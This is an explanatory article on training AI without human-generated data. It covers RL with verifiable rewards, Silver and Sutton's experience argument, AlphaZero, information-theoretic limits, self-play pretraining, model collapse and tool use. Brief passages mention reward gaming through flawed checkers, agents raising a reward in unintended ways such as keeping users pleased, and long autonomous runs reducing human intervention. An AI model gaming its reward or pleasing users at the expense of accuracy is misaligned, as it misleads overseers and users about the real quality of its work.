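# Can AI systems improve through tools and sensors without human-generated data?

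## What it means to learn without human-generated data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Systems such as ChatGPT acquired most of their knowledge by imitating what people had written, and developers then tuned them on examples and ratings that people supplied. Human-generated data is the text, examples, labels and ratings that people produce and developers use to train a model. Since about 2024, a growing part of training has used other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests or crashes, whether proof-checking software accepts an argument, or what a sensor measures. It is an open question whether AI systems can keep improving from such signals as people contribute less and less. The question is also ambiguous, because people contribute to training at several points, and a system can do without them at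 one point while depending on them at all the others.

### How developers train a language model

The first stage is pretraining. At each position in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token the human author wrote more probable. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The weights come to encode grammar, arithmetic and chemistry without anyone entering facts by hand, because these help to predict the next token.

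The later stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score, called the reward, is a number that measures how well an attempt went. The environment is whatever the system acts on and gets results from, such as a code interpreter, a board game or a room. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. For a language model, an attempt is usually written reasoning followed by an answer, and training aims to raise the average reward over many problems.

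Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out one widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt i an "advantage" that compares its reward r with those of the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

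Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves some of the time, and a way to score the attempts.

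The score can come from people or from a checker, a procedure that scores an attempt without a person judging it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Checkers include software test suites and proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. When a checker computes the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

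### Four places where people come in

"Without human data" can mean that people did not supply at least one of the text, the problems, the reward, or the environment. A system can easily learn without one of these coming from people while still relying on them for another.

Human-written text is the hardest kind of human-generated data to remove from a language model's training. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, without imitating human games. A language model, however, is almost by definition pretrained on human writing, and during reinforcement learning it produces only outputs that pretraining made at least slightly probable.

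People also usually write the problems. A competition question or programming exercise may not need a human grader, but someone chose it, and that choice determines what the model practises.

A reward can depend on human work even when the scoring is automatic. A program may compare a model's answer with the number in an answer key, but a person worked out that key, and each new problem needs a new entry. Yang and colleagues therefore class such training as human supervision of every instance.

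The environment is the last of the four. People wrote the rules of chess, the Python interpreter and Lean. A physical environment differs in that people build the thermometer but don't make up the temperature it measures.

A language model that invents its own programming puzzles and scores its solutions by running them doesn't need people to write the problems or answers. It still depends on the human text it was trained on and on an interpreter that people built.

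### The ladder from L0 to L4

Yang and colleagues sort training methods onto five levels according to what people must go on supplying while the model learns.

| Level | What people still supply during training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | An answer, preference or judgement for each training problem | Maths with an answer key; code with a test suite for each task; the human comparisons in RLHF |
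| L1: human-grounded evaluation | Criteria, which a reusable evaluator applies to many attempts | The reward model in RLHF; a language model that grades answers against a rubric |
| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Most of the problems and environments | Acceptance by a proof assistant; the result of a game; the model's own confidence |
| L3: experience beyond human design | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions | A proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them |
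| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | An idealised loop in which model, rewards and tasks all develop together |

L0 is broader than its name suggests. Along with human ratings, it includes much of the RLVR that made language models good at mathematics and code, because each task comes with its own answer or tests. A proof assistant is at L2 because it can use the same fixed rules to check a proof of any statement, including one nobody has proved before. A single training pipeline can also span two levels, as RLHF does.

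Human goals and human-built tools remain at every level, including L4. Yang and colleagues state that their ladder describes who does the recurring work during learning, and that a high level does not show how capable or reliable the resulting system is, or how much human knowledge went into the equipment.

A higher level also does not mean that feedback is more grounded. Grounded feedback comes from the consequences of an action, not from someone's opinion of it. L2 includes both grounded signals, such as the result of running a program, and ungrounded ones, such as the model's confidence in its own answer. Rewarding a model for its confidence requires no human rater, but it can reinforce a mistake that all the model's attempts share. Moving up the ladder introduces other errors too, because incomplete tests reward unintended behaviour and automatically generated tasks can be invalid, too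 easy or too hard.

### The argument for experience

The best-known case for moving AI beyond human data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, written for an MIT Press book. Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and was central to AlphaZero. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. They argued that AI would soon stop relying mainly on human data.

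Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve an already strong model, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. They call the slowdown demonstrable but give no figures, so a reader has to take it largely on trust. They also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are missing from what people have written so far, which more data of the same kind would not fix. That seems right, although some of what is missing could still be derived from existing text. A new theorem can follow from axioms already written down, whereas somebody or something has to observe tomorrow's rainfall.

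Silver and Sutton think that any fixed procedure for generating training data, including having a model write its own text, falls behind as the model improves. They want data that gets better as the agent (a system that acts in an environment) does, and they think the agent can get it by interacting with its environment. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

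An expert rater who scores a proposed cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out. If an agent finds a strategy that is better than it looks, the rater scores it too low and training steers the agent away from it. Silver and Sutton conclude that such "prejudgement" usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That wording is probably too strong, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, so the ceiling must lie somewhere above the rater's own ability. But it is hard to see how there could be no ceiling at all.

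Silver and Sutton's remedy is a grounded reward, which is based on signals from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength. People can be part of the environment that produces these signals. Silver and Sutton count it as experience when someone eats the cake and says whether it was tasty, because that person is reporting a consequence. Under Yang and colleagues' definitions, the same report seems to belong at L0, as a human judgement on a single instance. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a training run used human data even if they agree on all the facts about it.

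Many grounded rewards arrive late, which is why Silver and Sutton argue for "streams", in which agents keep learning over months or years and accept a short-term loss for the sake of a much later result. The chat models of early 2025 mostly handled short exchanges and carried little from one to the next. Physics World reported that Silver illustrates the point in his talks with a video of an infant exploring its toys, and NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reported the same of Sutton.

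They extend the argument from what a model knows to how it reasons. An agent that learned to reason from experts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from experts 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. They argue that a system without such contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

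Reinforcement learning is decades old, so Silver and Sutton also have to explain why they expect more from it now. They argue that earlier systems mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft in simulators with a clear score, but never moved on to open-ended problems where the score is unclear. Language models gained great breadth from human text, but in the process the field gave up many of the methods that let an agent discover things for itself. They think agents that can operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard as a person now have an environment broad enough to combine breadth with discovery.

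Silver and Sutton still give people a role in training. Nobody could steer an agent with a single fixed reward, so they suggest a reward with two layers. A user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent then learns at length from those measurements, while the user's occasional reports of satisfaction or displeasure correct the combination. They write that "a small amount of human data may facilitate" a large amount of autonomous learning. This concession makes their position much easier to defend. They predict that experience will eventually far exceed human data in scale, which is consistent with a training run that uses some human text and feedback.

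### Who is acting on it, and the objections

Both authors have since founded companies that sound more radical than the chapter. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, dates from November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Huang and Lin, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, which invested in the company, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "a system that discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience", with no pretraining.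 Skipping pretraining would remove human text, the one input that every language model keeps.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab on 13 July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. They want to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In November they announced a funding round led jointly by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The amount is undisclosed, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, they say, the world is far more complex than any simulator.

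Sutton also seems to have become more critical of the available tools. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that, at Oak Lab's launch, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

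The programme faces several objections. Human text records centuries of experience, which a system that starts from nothing would have to gather again. Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a base model had already drawn from that text, in which case the gains will run out. Many tasks that people care about, such as creative writing, have several good outcomes and, as Yang and colleagues point out, no deterministic check. An agent that maximises a number may find ways to raise it that nobody wanted, including ways of keeping its user pleased. Silver and Sutton accept that physical trials take time however clever the agent is, and they count this as a possible natural brake on AI self-improvement. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. Networks that keep learning tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, a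 fault called catastrophic forgetting. According to the news site The Decoder, Sutton treats the inability to learn continually as the main problem with today's systems, though he told Sequoia that the forgetting is "totally curable".

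## What a system can work out for itself and what it must observe

A chess program can work out from the rules alone that trading a queen for a pawn is usually a mistake. This knowledge is derivable, meaning it can be computed from rules or facts already given. A metallurgist with a new alloy has to pull a sample apart to learn exactly how much force it withstands. The alloy's strength is contingent information, a fact about this particular world that computation alone cannot supply. A system that lacks human data may need only computer time to get derivable knowledge, but for contingent information it needs an instrument, or someone to report what an instrument showed.

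### Chess from the rules alone

AlphaZero is the standard example of a system that derived its knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the game's result. The network starts with random weights. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations that follow promising lines of play forward, and the number of times it visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

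loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the forecast towards the actual result, the second moves the network's choices towards those the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the search in later games, so the search finds better moves for the network to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human chess knowledge, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. The trained system then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It had also discovered each of the twelve openings people play most often, without having seen a human game. A good deal of opening theory therefore seems to follow from the rules.

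Silver and colleagues list everything they built in: the exact rules, a network shaped to fit a board, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much random exploration to add) and a cap on the length of games. The list is short, but training took a lot of computation. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games.

The same approach would not work for the alloy, whose strength depends on its composition, its impurities, the size of its crystal grains and how fast it cooled. The boundary between what a system can work out and what it must observe is not sharp, however. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. But such a simulation would need the laws of physics, the physical constants and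 the state of the sample as inputs, and people learned those by measuring. What a system can derive depends on the information it starts with, which for chess is a set of rules that fits on a page.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory makes the limit exact. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a model trained on, and Y anything that the model produces. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only by way of X, the data-processing inequality holds:

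I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

In words, data that depends on the world only through the model cannot add information about the world.

The proof is short. The information that X and Y together carry about W splits up in two equivalent ways:

I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y)

The bar means "once we know". Once we know X, Y adds no information about W, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; Y) cannot exceed I(W; X).

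Suppose an alloy could fall into any of eight equally likely strength classes, which makes three bits of uncertainty. If the metallurgy texts in a model's training data rule out four of the classes, they remove one bit. The model could write a million pages about the alloy, and a second model trained on those pages would still have at most one bit of information about its strength. A single tensile test could supply the other two bits.

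*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to a model that repeatedly generates data and trains on it. Everything in this loop comes from the current model and its random numbers, so the loop cannot systematically gain information about its target. That information can come from fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier. The verifier has to stay fixed because one that changes along with the model is no longer an independent reference. In one training run the paper describes, a language model that had to infer its own grading criteria drifted even though the answers it graded stayed the same.

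A fixed verifier, however, may not provide facts about the physical world. A proof assistant is a program whose verdict follows from the axioms and the proof it is given. It can correct a model's mathematical mistakes indefinitely without providing any information about the alloy. A tensile-testing machine can provide that information because its output depends on the metal.

### How much a verdict can carry

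Even a signal from outside may carry very little information. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. When an attempt succeeds one time in eight, the verdict carries about 0.54 bits. When only 1% of attempts succeed, it carries

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

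At that rate, it takes about twelve attempts to get one bit. About four-fifths of the information comes from the rare successes, since each success carries 6.64 bits and each failure only 0.0145.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that reinforcement learning gets the strongest signal from problems the model solves about half the time. Group Relative Policy Optimization gets no signal from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, one of the formulas the paper uses to support its argument. That chance is over 99% when p is 50% but under 8% when p is 1%, so more than nine in ten groups are wasted on problems that hard.

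One remedy is to change where an attempt begins. When most attempts at a problem fail, the trainer replays the opening steps of a successful one and lets the model continue from there. If most succeed, it instead replays the opening of a failed attempt to make the problem harder. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the performance of ordinary training about twice as fast, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times as fast.

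Other signals carry much more information than a pass/fail verdict. A tensile test that distinguishes a thousand equally likely strengths gives about ten bits. When a model reads a page of 3,000 characters and is still uncertain by one bit about each character, it gets 3,000 bits, though many of these concern incidental choices of wording.

But a verdict only has to distinguish a correct proof or program from failed attempts, because the model has already written it out, perhaps in thousands of tokens. Most of what training then reinforces came from the model's own computation.

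### Why computation still helps

The data-processing inequality seems to rule out the kind of learning AlphaZero does. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm fit into a short program. Running that program adds no information in Claude Shannon's sense, yet it fills megabytes of network weights with knowledge of chess. Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules alone. No real player can do this, so a real player can learn things from the results of thousands of hours of play that it could not work out from the rules.

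*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes having information from having access to it. More computation can give a system better access to the information in its inputs, but only a new observation can add information that those inputs don't contain.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Take a random dataset X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, find the program P\* that minimises

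|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program, |P\*|, is the epiplexity. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random.

Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that assigns every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates endlessly between 0 and 1 has little of either. English text has a lot of epiplexity, because predicting it well takes a long program that encodes grammar and facts.

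A system may be unable to work out a fact even when that fact is derivable in principle. The digits of π, for example, follow from a short formula, but they can look random to some observers. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) gave a million binary digits of π to a model trained on artificial sequences, and it still needed a full bit for every digit, which is no better than guessing. The model did better at predicting which whole numbers are prime, needing 0.28 bits per number, compared with 0.37 for predictions based only on how common primes are.

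Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation can create learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the models kept improving with more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and take about the same amount of computation to run, so the computation used to generate synthetic data is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

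A further experiment with rule 54 suggests that models learn this structure as a shortcut when they lack the computation for the full calculation. Models that could not simulate every step seemed to learn about the shapes that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that could work through the steps one by one did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Chess strategy is probably similar, since a player who could search every possible game would not need advice about controlling the centre.

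Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring the area under its loss curve above the final loss. They call this estimate crude. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and typically gives estimates several times smaller, though it usually ranks datasets in a similar order. Epiplexity counts all structure, useful or not, so a high value does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

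### Pretraining on programs that nobody wrote

If computation can create learnable structure, a model might do some of its pretraining without natural data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with two networks that started from random weights.

One network, the generator, writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Every string of instructions is a valid program, and with enough time and memory the language can express any computable process. An interpreter runs each program, sometimes with random input, to produce a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The other network, the learner, trains to predict each next byte. Neither network has been pretrained, whereas in most code-checked self-play, a model already trained on human text sets itself programming problems.

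The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Rewarding it for sequences that the learner finds hard to predict would fail, because it could simply output random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when its output would push the learner further along the path it has already been following. In round e, the reward for a program with output y is

r = | ⟨ ∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_{e/2} − θ_e) ⟩ |

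The gradient ∇L(y) gives the direction in which the learner's weights must change to predict y better. The difference θ_{e/2} − θ_e compares the weights at the halfway point of training so far with the weights now. P rescales each weight by the step size the training algorithm currently uses for it, and the angle brackets measure how well the two directions line up. A sequence the learner already predicts well produces almost no gradient, and noise produces a gradient in an unrelated direction, so both score low.

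The researchers chose this formula after trying several at small scale, so the reward depended on human judgement, though not on human text. The choice strongly affected the results. With one-million-parameter models, the learner needed 5.34 bits per byte to predict web text, compared with 8 for blind guessing. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, it needed 5.96. Random programs with no generator gave 7.75. Rewarding the actual drop in the learner's loss, which seems the more natural choice, gave 7.40, though some of those runs became unstable.

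#### Transfer to text, images and audio

Cowsik and colleagues then tested larger learners on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code without training them on any of it. Prediction improved with computation according to a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss in bits per byte, C the amount of computation, E a floor that the loss approaches, A a constant and α the rate of improvement. For web text, α was about 0.12, so using ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values of α for models trained directly on text range from about 0.05 to 0.10. For most other kinds of data, α was also broadly similar to published values, but for DNA it was very different.

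The comparison is easy to over-read. An exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches the floor, and the floor can be much higher for a model that has never seen any text. Cowsik and colleagues explain why it should be higher by splitting the usual data term in two:

L = E + a/N^κ + b/D_c^β + g/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, and a, b, g and the exponents are constants. D_c is the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the amount of universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting that appear in many kinds of data. Self-play adds to D_u but not to D_c. The third term therefore stays constant and raises the floor, while the last term shrinks along the observed curve if D_u grows as a power of training time.

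The researchers cautiously infer from the similar exponents that much of the benefit of ordinary training data may come from its universal structure. This is plausible, but they did not measure D_c and D_u separately, and other explanations could produce the same curves.

#### Random programs and hand-made grammars

The first control used the same programming language but drew programs at random, with shorter ones more likely. The learner improved much more slowly, so having every possible program available was not enough. The 164 million random programs included some for arithmetic progressions but none for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The trained generator had produced all of these by round 512. Random sampling at the same rate would probably have needed more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of them.

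In the second control, the learner trained on text from hand-made grammars, which are sets of rules that build nested phrases. This training beat self-play on text and code but did much worse on images, music and speech. At this scale, a little human knowledge about the form of language helped the learner predict language more than a search through all computable patterns did.

The self-play learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input, such as reversing strings, looking up paired values and adding numbers with totals that wrap around to 0 after 255. Its performance rose with more examples on all six tasks tested, which neither control achieved.

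Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed for later training. After self-play, a model with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million when starting from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million tokens, compared with 588 million. Its lead in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and these token counts exclude the self-play itself.

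#### What zero data leaves out

All of these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading language models, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. Natural data also influenced the "zero data" training run. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA, although this data never directly changed the weights.

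Scaling up would not remove the limit on facts. The learner may work out how lists and nested brackets behave, but the programs it trains on would contain the name of France's capital only by accident, and nothing would mark it as true. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with it, and they present self-play as a possible complement to natural data.

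Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens from randomly generated artificial languages that had no connection to any human one. They then froze its weights and gave it up to a million bytes of Wikipedia in each of six languages. As it processed the text, its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4. The model gained its ability to pick up a language from synthetic data, but everything specific to Hindi or Korean came from text that people had written. The researchers also chose the training setup by how well it transferred to natural language.

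### When a model trains on its own unfiltered output

AlphaZero also learns from data it generates, but the rules of the game determine each result, and search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Model collapse can occur when successive models train on raw model output without any similar scoring or search.

Sampling is the basic reason models lose information when each learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. The chance that the expression never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences has no evidence that it exists. More rare items disappear with repeated rounds, and nothing in the loop brings them back. By the data-processing inequality, information about the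 original data cannot increase, and sampling gaps and imperfect training usually make it decrease.

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous in 2024. They found, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), that indiscriminate training on generated content caused "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanished and the model's behaviour narrowed. In later theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues proved a stronger form of collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from more data. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, argued that the severity depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training, according to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026).

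Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether synthetic data replaces real data or adds to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but also cites a proof that training stays stable when the share of real data is high enough. Few developers would discard all their human text, so the 2024 result predicts poorly how generated text on the web will affect future models. It is more relevant to a system meant to learn without any human data.

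Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separated the effect of synthetic data from that of longer training. They trained two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, over five generations, with each generation trained only on text from the one before. For each model, they also ran a control with the same number of tokens and training steps but a fresh sample of real text every generation. They then measured both versions' perplexity on real text that neither had seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

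After five generations, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times. Continued training on real data alone raised the Pythia control's perplexity from 23.2 to about 30, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the damage from synthetic text. The evidence is limited because Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once and did not test mixtures of real and synthetic text.

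A closed loop can nevertheless improve a model for a while. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that a model improved in several subjects by training on problems it generated from short topic descriptions alone. The method checks whether answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct, so it "can only amplify existing knowledge", and mistakes the model makes consistently still enter the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* that the accuracy of one such system peaked in the fourth of fifteen rounds and then declined.

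An outside check can make synthetic data useful for training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data did substantially better than those trained on unverified data, and in some settings better than those trained on the full human-written dataset.

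## Learning from running code and using software tools

Code is the easiest model output to check independently because a computer can run it. The result depends on what the program does, not on how convincing it looks. A program's output can be derived from its code and inputs, so running it usually adds no facts about the physical world. But running code can keep correcting a model's mistakes about the programs it writes throughout training.

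### One training step on a coding problem

A coding contest problem might ask for the length of the longest rising stretch in a list of numbers. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) train on about 12,200 contest problems. They explain that the problem statement typically includes one to four public tests, each an input with its correct output. A larger set of private tests, which the model never sees, covers unusual inputs and running-time limits.

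The model reads the problem statement and makes eight attempts, each with some reasoning and a program. A sandbox, an isolated space where faulty code can do no damage, runs each program on the private tests. Say one program crashes on an empty list, one is too slow on a long list, four print wrong numbers and two pass every test. The two that pass get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, no matter how many tests they passed.

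The group-relative formula introduced earlier then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two passes out of eight, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. More generally, if a fraction p of the group passes,

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets +0.38, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would not change these values, because the formula removes the scale of the rewards.

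The last part of the step changes the weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, give a standard form of the update, which amounts to maximising

average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)·A) − β·KL

A is an attempt's advantage, and ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made it. The "clip" holds ρ between two limits. If the upper limit is 1.2, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. The model then attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats.

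The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a sensible line in a failed program becomes less probable along with the mistake that made the program fail. The model learns to distinguish the two only through repetition over many problems, which is why large training runs use many attempts. For the language model Step 3.5 Flash, the Chinese company StepFun sampled 16 responses to each of 256 reasoning problems, 4,096 in total, before each round of updates, according to the StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

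People wrote the contest problems and usually the tests, so this training is still at L0 on the ladder described earlier. The tests also cover only some of the possible inputs, so a system can score well by exploiting a flaw in the checker, which is called reward gaming.

### Execution as feedback, and what it costs

A model can also use test results during an attempt. If it sees which test failed and what its program printed, it can revise the program before submitting it. Maimon and colleagues cite earlier work by Gehring and colleagues in which such feedback improved programming performance. The trainer still rewards the final program, but the model also learns how to respond to error messages.

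Running code can be slow, and getting it to run can be difficult. Software may need particular versions of many other packages, and an unfinished program may not run at all. One run of MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, can take nine hours, which is too long to wait for each reward when training needs thousands of attempts.

Maimon and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by teaching models to predict what a program will do. They recorded the line-by-line execution of about 30 million Python functions and had a language model turn the records into plain-language explanations, discarding any that reached the wrong output. After training on this material, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly predicted the output of short functions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% when trained without it.

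The models could then check their own contest solutions without running them. A model wrote several programs, simulated each on the public tests and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most. This raised accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, though real execution still worked somewhat better. The method seems useful for saving computing time, but it still needs an interpreter because the training data came from real runs.

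### How models learn to use tools

A model that can call a calculator doesn't need to do long division itself, but it has to learn when to call the calculator and what input to give it. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) found an early way to teach this without labelling each call by hand. They gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model access to a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

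For each tool, the researchers wrote a few demonstrations. The model used these as a guide to insert possible calls into ordinary web text, and software executed every call. The researchers kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction loss on the words that follow, given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. A call is therefore kept only if the tool's result lowers the loss by at least τ. The loss covers the next five tokens, with the nearest counting most.

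The paper uses an example sentence in which 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 2% without the calculator and 80% once it sees 400/1400 = 0.29. The first token has a weight of one-third, so the loss falls by ln(40)/3, or about 1.23. With a threshold of 1, the filter would keep this call. At that threshold, it kept 60,974 examples of Wikipedia searches but only 994 of calculations. Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

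The resulting model beat the best version without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 points on three tests of factual recall, and also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. In 98.1% of cases it called the question-answering system, itself a language model trained on human text. People also supplied the training signal, since a call counted as useful only if it helped predict what a human author had written next. A correct and valuable result would have been filtered out if the author never mentioned it.

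#### Rewarding the outcome

Developers now also train agents on the outcome of a whole sequence of tool calls. An agent fixing a bug may search the files, read a function, run the tests, edit the code and run the tests again before it gets any reward. If the final tests pass, the trainer makes all the agent's choices more probable. This method needs no human-written text showing where each call belongs, but it makes it harder to learn which calls mattered, especially in coding sessions that the StepFun Team say can exceed 100 turns.

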